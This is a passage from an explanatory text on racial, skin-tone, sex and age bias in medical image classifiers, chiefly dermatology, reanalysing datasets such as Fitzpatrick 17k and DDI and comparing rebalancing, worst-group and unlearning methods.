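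With basic instructions, the models' accuracy differed between the versions to a statistically significant degree in ten cases, but in none when the models were told to reason step by step. Black patients accounted for four of the ten cases of significantly lower accuracy by race. An even split among the four groups would give two or three, so the evidence that Black patients fared worst is weak. The experiment shows that a stated race or sex can change a diagnosis when the medical facts are the same. It can't show whether a model would respond the same way to a race it had to infer from the image.

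## Testing classifiers on darker skin, from 2021

Adamson and Smith warned in 2018 that skin classifiers might do worse on darker skin. Checking this required images with both a diagnosis and a skin-tone label. In 2021 Groh and colleagues released Fitzpatrick 17k, a large set of such images. They took 12,672 photographs from DermaAmin and 3,905 from Atlas Dermatologico, both online dermatology atlases. Workers at Scale AI labelled the skin types. The collection covers 114 conditions, with 53 to 653 images of each. About two-thirds of the images show inflammatory diseases such as rashes.

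Lighter skin appears in 7,755 of the images and darker skin in 2,168. The imbalance is worse for cancer, where about 200 of 2,263 malignant images show darker skin. For 25 of the conditions, there are no type VI images. Nobody knows how many of the atlases' diagnoses were confirmed by biopsy. A dermatologist who checked 504 images thought that 69 per cent clearly showed the stated condition and 3.4 per cent had the wrong label. Later audits also found duplicates.

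### Training on some skin types and testing on others

Groh and colleagues trained a network to pick the right condition out of 114. Random guessing would be correct 0.9 per cent of the time. They first split the images at random, then trained on two neighbouring skin types and tested on the other four. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for each type.

| Training images | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
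|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types (12,751) | 15.8 | 16.9 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 15.5 |
| I–II only (7,755) | – | – | 15.9 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| III–IV only (6,089) | 10.0 | 13.0 | – | – | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| V–VI only (2,168) | 4.4 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 | – | – |

After training on all skin types, the network showed no steady trend with skin tone and did best on type V, one of the scarcer types. After training on only two types, it tended to do best on the types closest to them. Type V gives the clearest comparison because two of these training runs were tested on the same type V images. Accuracy was 10.1 per cent after training on 7,755 images of lighter skin and 21.1 per cent after training on 6,089 images of types III and IV. The smaller training set gave about twice the accuracy, so the number of training images can't explain the difference.

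But the mix of diseases also differed by skin type. In this collection, one form of basal cell carcinoma appears mostly on types I and II, while a scaly rash called pityriasis rubra pilaris appears mostly on darker types. A network trained on more of the diseases common among the type V images should do better on those images regardless of skin colour. The experiment is decent evidence for training on patients like those in the test, but it doesn't separate the effect of skin colour from that of disease. It also scored whether the network named the exact condition, which is a poor guide to how many cancers a classifier would miss.

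### Biopsied lesions from Stanford

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, tried to match diseases across skin tones. They searched ten years of Stanford's records for biopsied lesions that clinic staff had photographed, usually with a smartphone from about six inches away. For each lesion on type V or VI skin, they looked for one on type I or II skin with the same biopsy diagnosis, photographed within three years of the first, from a patient of the same sex and within ten years in age. If there was none, they accepted a lesion from a similar diagnostic category, so that both groups had the same proportion of cancers.

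The resulting collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), has 656 clinical images from 570 patients. Of these, 208 show lighter skin (49 malignant) and 207 show darker skin (48 malignant). The other 241 show skin types III and IV, which the team did not match to other images.

They tested three classifiers that sort lesions into malignant and benign. ModelDerm is an online program whose training images came from white and Asian patients. The team built DeepDerm themselves, with data and settings similar to those of Esteva and colleagues, and trained the same kind of network on HAM10000 alone. For each one they used the threshold that had worked best on its original test images. Three dermatologists also judged every photograph, and their majority vote counted as the answer. The study's preprint gives these results:

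| | AUROC on original test | AUROC on all of DDI | AUROC, lighter / darker | Sensitivity, lighter / darker | Specificity, lighter / darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.75 / 0.89 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.38 / 0.68 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

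All three classifiers had a lower AUROC on darker skin, as Adamson and Smith had predicted. DeepDerm detected 34 of the 49 cancers on lighter skin but only 11 of the 48 on darker skin.

### How much 48 cancers can show

With 48 cancers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for DeepDerm's sensitivity on darker skin is about 0.13 to 0.37. On lighter skin it is 0.55 to 0.80. The estimated gap in sensitivity is 0.46, with an interval of about 0.27 to 0.61. That range is wide, but even its lower end is well above zero.

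The AUROC gaps are less certain. The gap for the HAM10000 network is 0.15, with a plausible range of about 0.03 to 0.27, calculated from the preprint's confidence intervals. For DeepDerm (0.11) and ModelDerm (0.09), the range includes zero, so either gap could be due to chance. All three gaps are in the same direction, but they come from the same 97 cancers, so they are not independent evidence.

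### Uncommon diseases and misplaced thresholds

The matching also left the two groups with different kinds of cancer. Common cancers, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, made up 42 of the 49 malignant lesions on lighter skin but only 16 of the 48 on darker skin. The rest were uncommon diseases, such as mycosis fungoides (a lymphoma of the skin) and Kaposi sarcoma, which were probably rare or absent in the classifiers' training data. So the cancers on darker skin were harder to classify, and that alone could lower accuracy.

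Daneshjou and colleagues repeated the analysis without the uncommon diseases:

| Common diseases only | AUROC, lighter / darker | Sensitivity, lighter / darker |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.25 |
| DeepDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.31 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| Dermatologists | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

ModelDerm's AUROC gap disappeared. The other two networks still had gaps, but with only 16 cancers left on darker skin, these could easily be due to chance. DeepDerm's sensitivity gap shrank only from 0.46 to 0.40, which is still too large to be due to chance.

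Most of that surviving gap in sensitivity comes from where DeepDerm's scores fall relative to the threshold, and a smaller part from its being worse at ranking cancers above harmless lesions on darker skin. It flagged 69 per cent of all the cancers and 62 per cent of the harmless lesions on lighter skin, compared with 23 per cent and 32 per cent on darker skin. It was close to useless in both groups, and the main difference was that it flagged far fewer lesions of either kind on darker skin. Its AUROC there was 0.50, so a threshold low enough to catch 69 per cent of the cancers would also flag roughly 69 per cent of the harmless lesions, not far above the 62 per cent on lighter skin.

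The HAM10000 network is a more extreme case of a misplaced threshold. It had the highest AUROC of the three on DDI but found only about 6 per cent of the cancers, because it classified nearly every image as benign. Its sensitivities of 0.02 and 0.06 represent one and three detected cancers, too few to show whether skin tone affected its performance.

Neither thresholds nor darker skin can explain most of the fall from the original tests. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it was only 0.61 to 0.72 on lighter skin alone. Removing the uncommon diseases raised the overall AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09, a sixth to a third of what each classifier had lost. Much of the rest probably comes from the kind of image. The HAM10000 network had trained only on dermoscopic images, while DDI has ordinary photographs. A doctor had also thought every DDI lesion worth a biopsy, so the harmless ones look more like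 cancer than most moles do. Large falls also happen in tests not designed to study skin tone. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites an analysis of ISIC's 2019 contest in which the best entry's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0 to 58.8 per cent on images chosen to reflect clinical variety.

The team ruled out two other explanations. Image quality did not differ significantly between the groups. DeepDerm made more mistakes on images with rulers or ink, but these were less common in the photographs of darker skin, so they can't be why it did worse there.

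### The dermatologists' results

The dermatologists had a similar problem. They found 41 of the 49 cancers on lighter skin and 19 of the 48 on darker skin. (The preprint's text gives sensitivities of 0.72 and 0.59, but the p-value beside them fits the larger gap in its table.)

Uncommon diseases explain much of the dermatologists' lower sensitivity on darker skin. The dermatologists recognised about 28 per cent of the uncommon cancers as malignant in both groups, but the darker group had more of these cancers. With the same mix of cancers as the lighter group, their sensitivity on darker skin would have been about 0.58 instead of 0.40. On common diseases, they ranked lesions equally well in both groups but were more reluctant to call a lesion malignant on darker skin.

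Daneshjou and colleagues are concerned about training sets, because many developers label images with diagnoses that dermatologists made from photographs alone. In DDI, such diagnoses would have marked 60 per cent of the cancers on darker skin as benign. The researchers don't fault dermatologists for this, since in a clinic they can examine the patient and ask about the lesion's history.

### Whether fine-tuning on DDI is a cure

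The team then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network on DDI. They used 60 per cent of the images for training, 20 per cent for deciding when to stop training and 20 per cent for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

| | Lighter, before | Darker, before | Lighter, after | Darker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

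By these AUROCs, the networks no longer did worse on darker skin, and both scored higher than the dermatologists' 0.62 on that group. The improvement required only about 29 cancers on darker skin in each network's fine-tuning data.

It is a real improvement on these images, but it may not carry over to other clinics.

 

The training and test images came from the same clinics, with the same style of photograph and the same practice for deciding what to biopsy. Some patients supplied more than one image, and the preprint doesn't mention keeping each patient's images together in either the training set or the test set. All 20 splits use the same 656 images, and each test set has about ten cancers on darker skin, so the narrow confidence intervals understate how much the result might change with new patients.

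It is also unclear whether the networks learned how cancer looks on darker skin, adjusted to smartphone photographs, or learned to recognise the uncommon cancers concentrated in the darker-skinned group. Fine-tuning on only the lighter-skinned patients would help separate these explanations, and an external test would show whether the benefit holds outside Stanford.

The team also retrained DeepDerm with three methods meant to even out performance across groups of images, but the gap remained (at best 0.63 on lighter skin and 0.50 on darker skin). They concluded that the training data lacked diversity. That is plausible, but they had defined the groups by image source and diagnosis, not skin tone, so the methods did not directly target performance on darker skin.

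### A test from Bogotá and a pooled estimate

Morales-Forero and colleagues ran an external test with dermoscopic images, the kind HAM10000 contains. Their BOSQUE test set has 165 images from Bogotá, 107 of skin types I to III and 58 of types IV to VI. Biopsies confirmed only some of the diagnoses. The team trained five networks on HAM10000, and all five had much lower precision (the share of flagged lesions that are malignant) on darker skin. ResNet-50, a widely used network design, had a precision of 0.90 on lighter skin and 0.48 on darker skin.

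Low precision means false alarms, not missed cancers, so it doesn't support their interpretation that the networks miss cancers in darker-skinned patients. Precision also depends on how common cancer is. The reported rates imply that 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin were malignant, compared with 19 of the 58 on darker skin. With the same sensitivity and specificity it achieved on lighter skin, ResNet-50 would still have had a precision of only about 0.60 on darker skin. The difference in cancer rates therefore explains nearly three-quarters of the precision gap.

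Sensitivity and AUROC are fairer comparisons here. ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.89 on lighter skin and 0.79 on darker skin, and an AUROC of 0.88 and 0.78, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the darker-skin group had only 19 cancers, of which the network missed four. The results are consistent with either a moderate disadvantage for darker skin or no disadvantage.

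Tjiu and Lu pooled six studies, which should help with small numbers, and reported an AUROC of 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, a difference of −0.07. Some of the inputs are unsound. The review lists the DDI study as having 1,850 images and an AUROC of 0.90, whereas the DDI preprint has 656 images and AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.67. It lists another of the six as reporting only accuracy, yet includes it in the AUROC comparison. Its rules also allowed skin tone to be inferred from a country's population in some cases. The difference is in the same direction as in the DDI study, but its size deserves little weight.

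### Foundation models: skin tone or disease?

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that researchers have blamed skin tone too much. They compared four networks: one trained on HAM10000 and ISIC images, two dermatology foundation models (DermLIP and MONET), and DINOv3, a foundation model trained on everyday pictures. They left the networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their embeddings.

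On DDI, balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-tone groups. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest. Kunwor and colleagues also tested the cancer network on SCIN, a collection of photographs from US internet users, mostly of rashes and other non-cancerous conditions. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 on cancer images to 0.21 on SCIN, where DermLIP scored 0.36. The team concludes that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone.

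A network trained on cancers has no labels for rashes, so it can't name them. To test whether it could still tell them apart, the team checked how often an image's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding shared its diagnosis. For the cancer network, this was 42 percentage points above chance on cancer images but only 6 points above chance on SCIN. For DermLIP on SCIN, it was 23 points above chance. The cancer network did lack the features that separate one rash from another. However, the images also changed from dermoscopic to ordinary photographs, so the fall from 42 to 6 points doesn't isolate the effect of disease either.

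The skin-tone result from Kunwor and colleagues is also weaker than it looks, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images, of which perhaps 16 were malignant. If a classifier had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.65 in all three groups, chance alone would put the best and worst about 0.12 apart on average. The observed gaps are about that size, so they are consistent with either no difference or one too small for this test to detect. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers, but they treat DDI as matched for disease, although it is not matched for uncommon cancers.

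Better support for their view comes from Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. They tested a proprietary classifier on photographs taken by clinicians and by patients. Its errors were associated with several categories of skin condition but not with demographic factors. Resampling the patients' photographs to match the mix of diseases in the development data raised its accuracy on them from 71 to 79 per cent.

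### Chatbots and models that explain their diagnoses

Newer models produce text from a photograph, and their developers now often report results by skin type. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports accuracy of 53, 46, 55, 54, 49 and 48 per cent for types I to VI on part of Fitzpatrick 17k. Accuracy is slightly below average for types V and VI, but lowest for type II.

*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) instead reports each model's accuracy on the skin type where it did worst. On ten common diseases from Fitzpatrick 17k, SkinGPT-R1 did worst on type I (41.4 per cent), while two other medical models, MedGemma 1.5 (28.1 per cent) and LLaVA-Med (9.8 per cent), did worst on type VI. On DDI, the lowest scores were 7.1 per cent for SkinGPT-R1 and 1.4 per cent for LLaVA-Med. The paper presents this as a five-fold improvement, but a model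 that is right 7 per cent of the time is no use to those patients. A worst-group score also rises when a model improves for everyone, so it doesn't measure the gap between skin types.

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases*, Nijjer, Bui and colleagues (2025) tested an older model, SkinGPT-4, on 300 SCIN cases and found a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin. If the cases were spread evenly over the six skin types, each type had 50, and the difference could be off by nearly 0.2 in either direction.

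Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested whether telling a chatbot the patient's skin type makes its diagnoses more accurate. They showed all 656 DDI images to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four times, once with no skin type, once with the right one and twice with a wrong one. Gemini was more accurate than ChatGPT, but stating the skin type did not significantly improve accuracy. A chatbot could still be less accurate on darker skin even if stating the skin type doesn't affect its answers.

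### Why the findings vary

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different skin types. DDI compares types I and II with types V and VI, while BOSQUE counts type IV as darker skin, which should make any gap smaller. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) found no clearly significant AUROC differences by skin type in PROVE-AI, a set of skin-cancer images, but it compared type I with type II, so the result doesn't show how classifiers perform on darker skin. Studies of rashes and studies of cancer also test different abilities, and a network could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

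Many of the tests also share the same patients. Kunwor and colleagues, Bhagwat and colleagues, the SkinGPT-R1 developers and *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* all used DDI, and Tjiu and Lu included the original study in their pool. Of the 48 cancers on darker skin in DDI, 32 are uncommon. This and anything else unusual about those cases can affect the results of several papers in the same way, which can look like replication.

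The biggest problem is probably that the test sets contain too few cancers on darker skin. A study needs about 290 cancers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.7. BOSQUE has 19 on darker skin. Daneshjou and colleagues searched ten years of biopsy records at a large American medical centre and ended up with 48.

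## Rebalancing the images already held, from 2020

Collecting enough new images of cancer on darker skin takes a long time. In the meantime, developers can change how much each existing image counts in training. This takes little work and acts directly on the average loss that favours the larger group. But it adds no new patients, so the network can't learn any sign of disease that the existing images lack.

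### Undersampling, oversampling and reweighting

Suppose a training set of N images covers G groups, with n_g images from group g. Ordinary training weights each group's average loss by the group's share of the images, n_g/N. Rebalancing replaces that weight with 1/G, so every group counts equally.

Undersampling does this by keeping only as many images from each group as the smallest group has. Oversampling repeats each image from group g about n_max/n_g times, where n_max is the size of the largest group. Reweighting shows every image once but multiplies its loss by

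w_g = N / (G × n_g)

In *LesionTABE*, Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026) count 2,158 malignant images in Fitzpatrick 17k, of which 742 show type II skin and 60 type VI. The table shows what skin-type groups of equal size would require.

| Skin type | Malignant images | Kept by undersampling | Times shown by oversampling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 453 | 60 | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| II | 742 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
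| III | 456 | 60 | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| IV | 301 | 60 | 2.5 | 1.19 |
| V | 146 | 60 | 5.1 | 2.46 |
| VI | 60 | 60 | 12.4 | 5.99 |

Undersampling leaves 360 images and discards the other 1,798, including 86 of the 146 cancers on type V skin, which are themselves scarce. Random error in anything the network estimates from all the images together would be about 2.4 times as large as without undersampling.

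Oversampling keeps every image, but each pass through the training set now has 4,452 showings, so training takes about twice as long. The network also sees the same 60 photographs of type VI skin 12 times per pass and may memorise them, backgrounds included. Developers usually rotate, flip or brighten the copies, which makes memorising harder but adds no new patients. Oversampling also repeats labelling mistakes. If 3.4 per cent of the diagnoses are wrong, as a dermatologist's check of Fitzpatrick 17k suggested, about two of the 60 images are mislabelled, and together they account for about 25 showings per pass.

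Reweighting is meant to give the same average as oversampling without the longer passes, but it makes training less steady. A network usually adjusts its weights after each small batch of images, and about 40 per cent of random batches of 32 would contain no image of cancer on type VI skin. When such an image does appear, it counts six times as much as an average image.

If losses vary about equally within each group, the reweighted average is as noisy as a plain average over G²/Σ(1/n_g) images, where G is the number of groups and n_g is the number of images in group g. Here that is about 1,105 images. Undersampling estimates the same average from only 360 images, so it is a poor choice unless computing time is very limited.

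Developers don't have to make the groups exactly equal. Ansari, Chakraborti and Das, in *Algorithmic Fairness in Lesion Classification by Mitigating Class Imbalance*, give a general formula for how often to draw each diagnosis, which works equally well for skin types. In its simplest form, the chance of drawing group g is n_g^γ / Σ n^γ, where n_g is the number of images in the group. With γ = 1, type VI supplies 2.8 per cent of the cancers the network sees, as in the original collection. With γ = 0 it supplies a sixth. With γ = 0.5 it supplies 7.2 per cent, and the network sees each type VI image about 3.5 times as often as each type II image.

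Equal weights also don't remove the conflict when two groups need different rules. In the earlier example of a single cut-off for redness, the best values were 10 for lighter skin and 4 for darker skin, and training on a 94-to-6 mix gave 9.64. Equal weights would give 7, which is 3 away from the best value for each group. The extra loss on darker skin would fall from 31.8 to 9, but on lighter skin it would rise from 0.13 to 9. A real network can avoid this compromise only with enough different examples from both groups.

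The choice of method may matter less than where the test images come from. Ansari and colleagues trained a network on five diagnoses from the Asan collection, which has mainly Asian patients, with each of nine existing methods for rebalancing or blending the images. Balanced accuracy was 77 to 81 per cent on new Asan images but 36 to 44 per cent on ISIC images, which are mainly of pale skin. Their own method, which blends pairs of images and draws more often from diagnoses the network classifies badly, scored 80 per cent on Asan and 48 per cent on ISIC. They present the ISIC results as a test across skin tones, but Asan's images are ordinary photographs and ISIC's are dermoscopic, so the type of image could account for much of the fall.

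### Experiments that control the mix

For *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias*, Pope, Hassanuzzaman and colleagues (2024) used the 3,623 dermoscopic images in the ISIC archive that had a skin-type label. None showed type V or VI, so the researchers compared types I and II, which they called light, with types III and IV, which they called dark. They trained one network on two-thirds of these images, five-sixths of which were light, and another on two-thirds of an undersampled set of about 500 images, half light and half dark. They tested each network on the remaining third of its own set.

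They measured bias by disparate impact, the share of dark-skin images that the network called malignant divided by the same share for light-skin images. They treated a ratio below 0.80 as biased. The ratio was 0.58 for the first network and 0.68 for the second, so they concluded that imbalance was not the cause of the bias and that the networks were learning features related to skin tone.

The counts in the paper don't support this conclusion:

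| | Original set, I–II | Original set, III–IV | Balanced set, I–II | Balanced set, III–IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 898 | 189 | 76 | 79 |
| Actually malignant | 27% | 14% | 58% | 30% |
| Called malignant | 28% | 16% | 55% | 34% |
| Sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Specificity | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Cancer was about twice as common in the light-skin images in both sets, so even a perfect classifier would have had a disparate impact of about 0.53 and failed the test. The published figure of 0.68 uses 38 flagged light-skin images, but the paper's table has 42, which would give 0.62. Sensitivity is the better comparison, and it was 0.10 lower on types III and IV before balancing and 0.14 lower after. With only 27 and 24 cancers in those groups, either difference could easily be due to chance.

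The undersampling made the groups equal in size but not in cancer rate. From the balanced set, the network still learned that a lesion on light skin was about twice as likely to be malignant. That difference alone can create a gap between the groups at a shared threshold. To remove that effect, Pope and colleagues would have had to balance skin type within each diagnosis.

Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, did balance the diagnoses. He trained one network on 150 photographs of skin types I to III and another on 150 of types IV and V, each with equal numbers of melanomas and basal cell carcinomas, and tested each on 30 photographs of the same skin types. The first network classified 17 correctly and the second 15; guessing would average 15. Aggarwal concluded that developers need more images of darker skin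 than of lighter skin to reach equal accuracy. That may be true, but a difference of two photographs between networks performing at or near chance isn't evidence for it.

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment that varied sex and age, which the ISIC archive records far more often than skin type. They started with 71,035 dermoscopic images and removed duplicates, images without a recorded age and repeat images of the same patient, which left 35,884 lesions.

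They then used linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity within fixed limits, to find the largest number of malignant lesions they could use. The limits were the numbers available for each sex, age band and diagnosis, and the proportions the researchers wanted. For example, there were 2,206 usable malignant lesions from men, so a set that was 95 per cent male could have at most 116 from women. The researchers made seven sets, from all male to all female, and cut them to the same size, with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and the same balance of ages. They repeated the process five times and always tested on equal numbers of men and women.

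The ordinary network had a higher AUROC for men when men supplied at least 75 per cent of the training lesions. It did equally well on both sexes when women supplied 50, 75 or 95 per cent, and did better on women only when the training set had no men.

The results for age were different. Raumanns and colleagues trained networks on images of mostly younger patients, mostly older patients, or equal numbers from five age bands. In all three cases, the AUROC was highest for patients aged 50 or under and tended to fall with age. Wrinkles and uneven pigment may hide the signs of cancer in older skin. The youngest band may also have been artificially easy to classify, because it covered everyone from birth to 50 and its cancers were mostly in patients close to 50. A network could partly separate cancers from moles in that band by how old the skin looked.

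The researchers ran no significance tests, and the set of mostly older patients had half as many training images as the set of mostly younger ones. Still, the gap persisted with equal numbers of older and younger patients, and a shortage of older patients can't explain that.

These results are consistent with each other if balancing corrects only the part of a gap caused by the mix of training images. Men and women seem to share most signs of skin cancer, so a network needs only some examples of each sex, and 5 per cent men was enough to remove the advantage for women. Larrazabal and colleagues' results on chest X-rays are also consistent with this explanation. Equal numbers do not close the gap if one group's disease is harder to see, as may be true for older skin, and they do not solve the threshold problem if disease rates differ, as in Pope and colleagues' dataset.

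The size of the dataset may also matter. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their results with a study of a commercial classifier trained on over 150,000 dermoscopic images, mostly from men, which showed no significant difference between the sexes. In a collection that large, even the smaller group supplies many examples. No public collection comes close to having many examples of cancers on type VI skin.

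### Minimising the worst group's loss

Equal weights assume that every group needs the same amount of attention. Worst-group training instead gives the most weight to whichever group the network currently handles worst. A common version, group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), looks for the network with the smallest value of

max L_g

where L_g is the average loss within group g and the maximum is over the groups. After each batch, the program multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.3 and 0.9. With η = 1, which is much larger than developers normally use, one update changes the weights to 0.35 and 0.65.

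The redness example shows how worst-group training differs from equal weighting. Suppose the disease is harder to recognise on darker skin, which adds 5 to that group's loss whatever the cut-off. Equal weighting still gives a cut-off of 7, with a loss of 9 on lighter skin and 14 on darker skin. Worst-group training moves the cut-off to 6.58, where both losses are 11.7.

If wrong labels add 40 instead of 5, worst-group training moves the cut-off to 4. That is the best value for darker skin, but the loss on lighter skin rises to 36. The method responds to a group's high loss in the same way whether the network has fitted the group poorly or nothing it could learn would lower the loss. It can also give a group too little weight, because a large network can memorise the group's 60 images and bring their training loss close to zero. The group then stops receiving extra weight, even if the network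 would still do badly on new patients from that group.

### Unlearning skin tone or ink

Adversarial unlearning tries to remove the information about a group or artefact from the network's embedding. The network has one output for the diagnosis and another that tries to predict, say, skin type from the same embedding. The second output learns to predict skin type as well as it can, while the layers that produce the embedding learn to minimise

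L_diagnosis − λ L_tone

Training adjusts these layers to make the skin-type output less accurate, and λ sets how much weight this gets relative to accurate diagnosis. If the training succeeds, the skin-type output is no more accurate than chance.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used such a method, Turning a Blind Eye (TABE), to make classifiers ignore ink marks and rulers. TABE adds a second penalty that pushes the extra output towards giving every answer equal probability. They later applied unlearning to skin tone, using their typology-angle labels. A bluish cast probably produced many of the "type VI" labels, so a network trained to ignore those labels would partly be learning to ignore the cast. That may be useful, but it has little to do with darker skin.

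Ink has no medical connection to cancer, so a network loses nothing useful by ignoring it. Skin tone does matter medically, because a doctor needs to know how dark the skin is to judge how red a rash is. A network that couldn't detect skin tone at all would have to use a single cut-off for everyone, but it also couldn't learn a separate, wrong rule for a group whose cancers doctors had often mislabelled. Whether unlearning skin tone helps therefore depends on what is wrong with the training set.

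Mexia Diaz and colleagues compared TABE with FairDisCo, which also uses adversarial training, and with a method that uses a variational autoencoder and resamples the images as it learns. They trained all three on Fitzpatrick 17k and tested them on PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs. They ran each method both with a network first trained on everyday pictures and with LesionCLIP, a dermatology foundation model. Their fairness score divides the lowest sensitivity in any skin-tone group by the highest, does the same for specificity, and averages the two ratios, so 1 means no difference between groups.

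| | Everyday pictures, internal test | Everyday pictures, external test | LesionCLIP, internal test | LesionCLIP, external test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| FairDisCo | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| TABE | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

Mexia Diaz and colleagues named the combination of TABE and LesionCLIP "LesionTABE". On the external test, its fairness score was 0.56, against 0.42 for ordinary training on the older network, and its balanced accuracy was 5 per cent higher. Switching to LesionCLIP without unlearning produced about a third of the improvement in fairness.

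The other results are uncertain. Only six of the 1,090 cancers and three of the 122 benign lesions in PAD-UFES-20 were on darker skin, so one or two changed diagnoses could change the score a lot. TABE's scores also varied between the five training runs by about 0.11 with LesionCLIP and 0.17 without it, at least as much as the improvement over ordinary training on the same network. FairDisCo had the best internal score with the older network but the worst external one.

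They also trained the methods to distinguish eczema from psoriasis, and tested them on SCIN, the collection of photographs from internet users. For this task they divided the lowest balanced accuracy in any skin-tone group by the highest. With LesionCLIP, FairDisCo scored 0.92 and TABE 0.80, but FairDisCo was less accurate overall. A method that does equally badly on every group also gets a high ratio, so the ratio means little without the accuracy.

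Raumanns and colleagues tried adversarial unlearning of sex and age on their controlled sets. They also did the reverse, training a network to predict sex or age alongside the diagnosis, hoping the extra task would lead to more general features. Neither method removed the advantage for men when the training set was mostly male. After training on women alone, both gave equal results for men and women, whereas the ordinary network had favoured women. Unlearning sex can't explain those equal results, because a network trained only on women has no difference between the sexes to unlearn.

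### Fairness that does not carry over to other hospitals

In the largest comparison of these methods, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They covered every combination of four labels (no finding, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four patient attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods and 12 settings per method, and trained each combination three times. The six methods were ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, two forms of adversarial unlearning, and a method that averages the network's weights over the course of training.

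They measured the gap in the rate of missed disease between two groups of patients, such as those aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. After ordinary training, gaps between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. For enlarged heart the gap was about 20 points, and GroupDRO and adversarial unlearning could close it while keeping a similar overall AUROC. Resampling reduced the gaps in some cases. They saw a similar pattern on skin images from ISIC and on photographs of the eye, where a small loss in overall performance could allow a much smaller gap.

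Yang and colleagues also measured how well a simple model could predict each patient's group from a network's embedding. Networks that carried more of this information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the label was "no finding" and 0.59 for sex when it was collapsed lung. Glocker and colleagues had shown that a network can carry information about race without using it for diagnosis, so a correlation doesn't settle whether these networks used group information. But a correlation across many networks is better evidence that they did than finding the information in a single network.

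Even at the original hospital, closing the gaps made the networks' probabilities for "no finding" less reliable in some groups than in others. This is unavoidable when disease rates differ between groups. In the earlier example with a shared threshold, a lesion with moderate signs had a 36 per cent chance of being cancer on lighter skin and 9 per cent on darker skin. To flag both at a threshold of 20 per cent, a network would have to report more than double the true probability for the patient with darker skin. A separate threshold for each group would flag both lesions and keep the probabilities correct, but the clinic would need to know each patient's group.

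The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections: three American, one Spanish and one Vietnamese. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher one elsewhere too. Fairness was much less predictable. Across the 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and below 0.5 in three more. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, so the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. It was −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals.

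A short identity shows how this can happen:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

Training at the old hospital controls only the first term on the right. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a network trained at Stanford classified sick men and sick women as healthy at about the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, opening a gap of about three points. The new hospital's scanners, labels or patients had affected the two sexes differently, which balancing the Stanford data could not have revealed.

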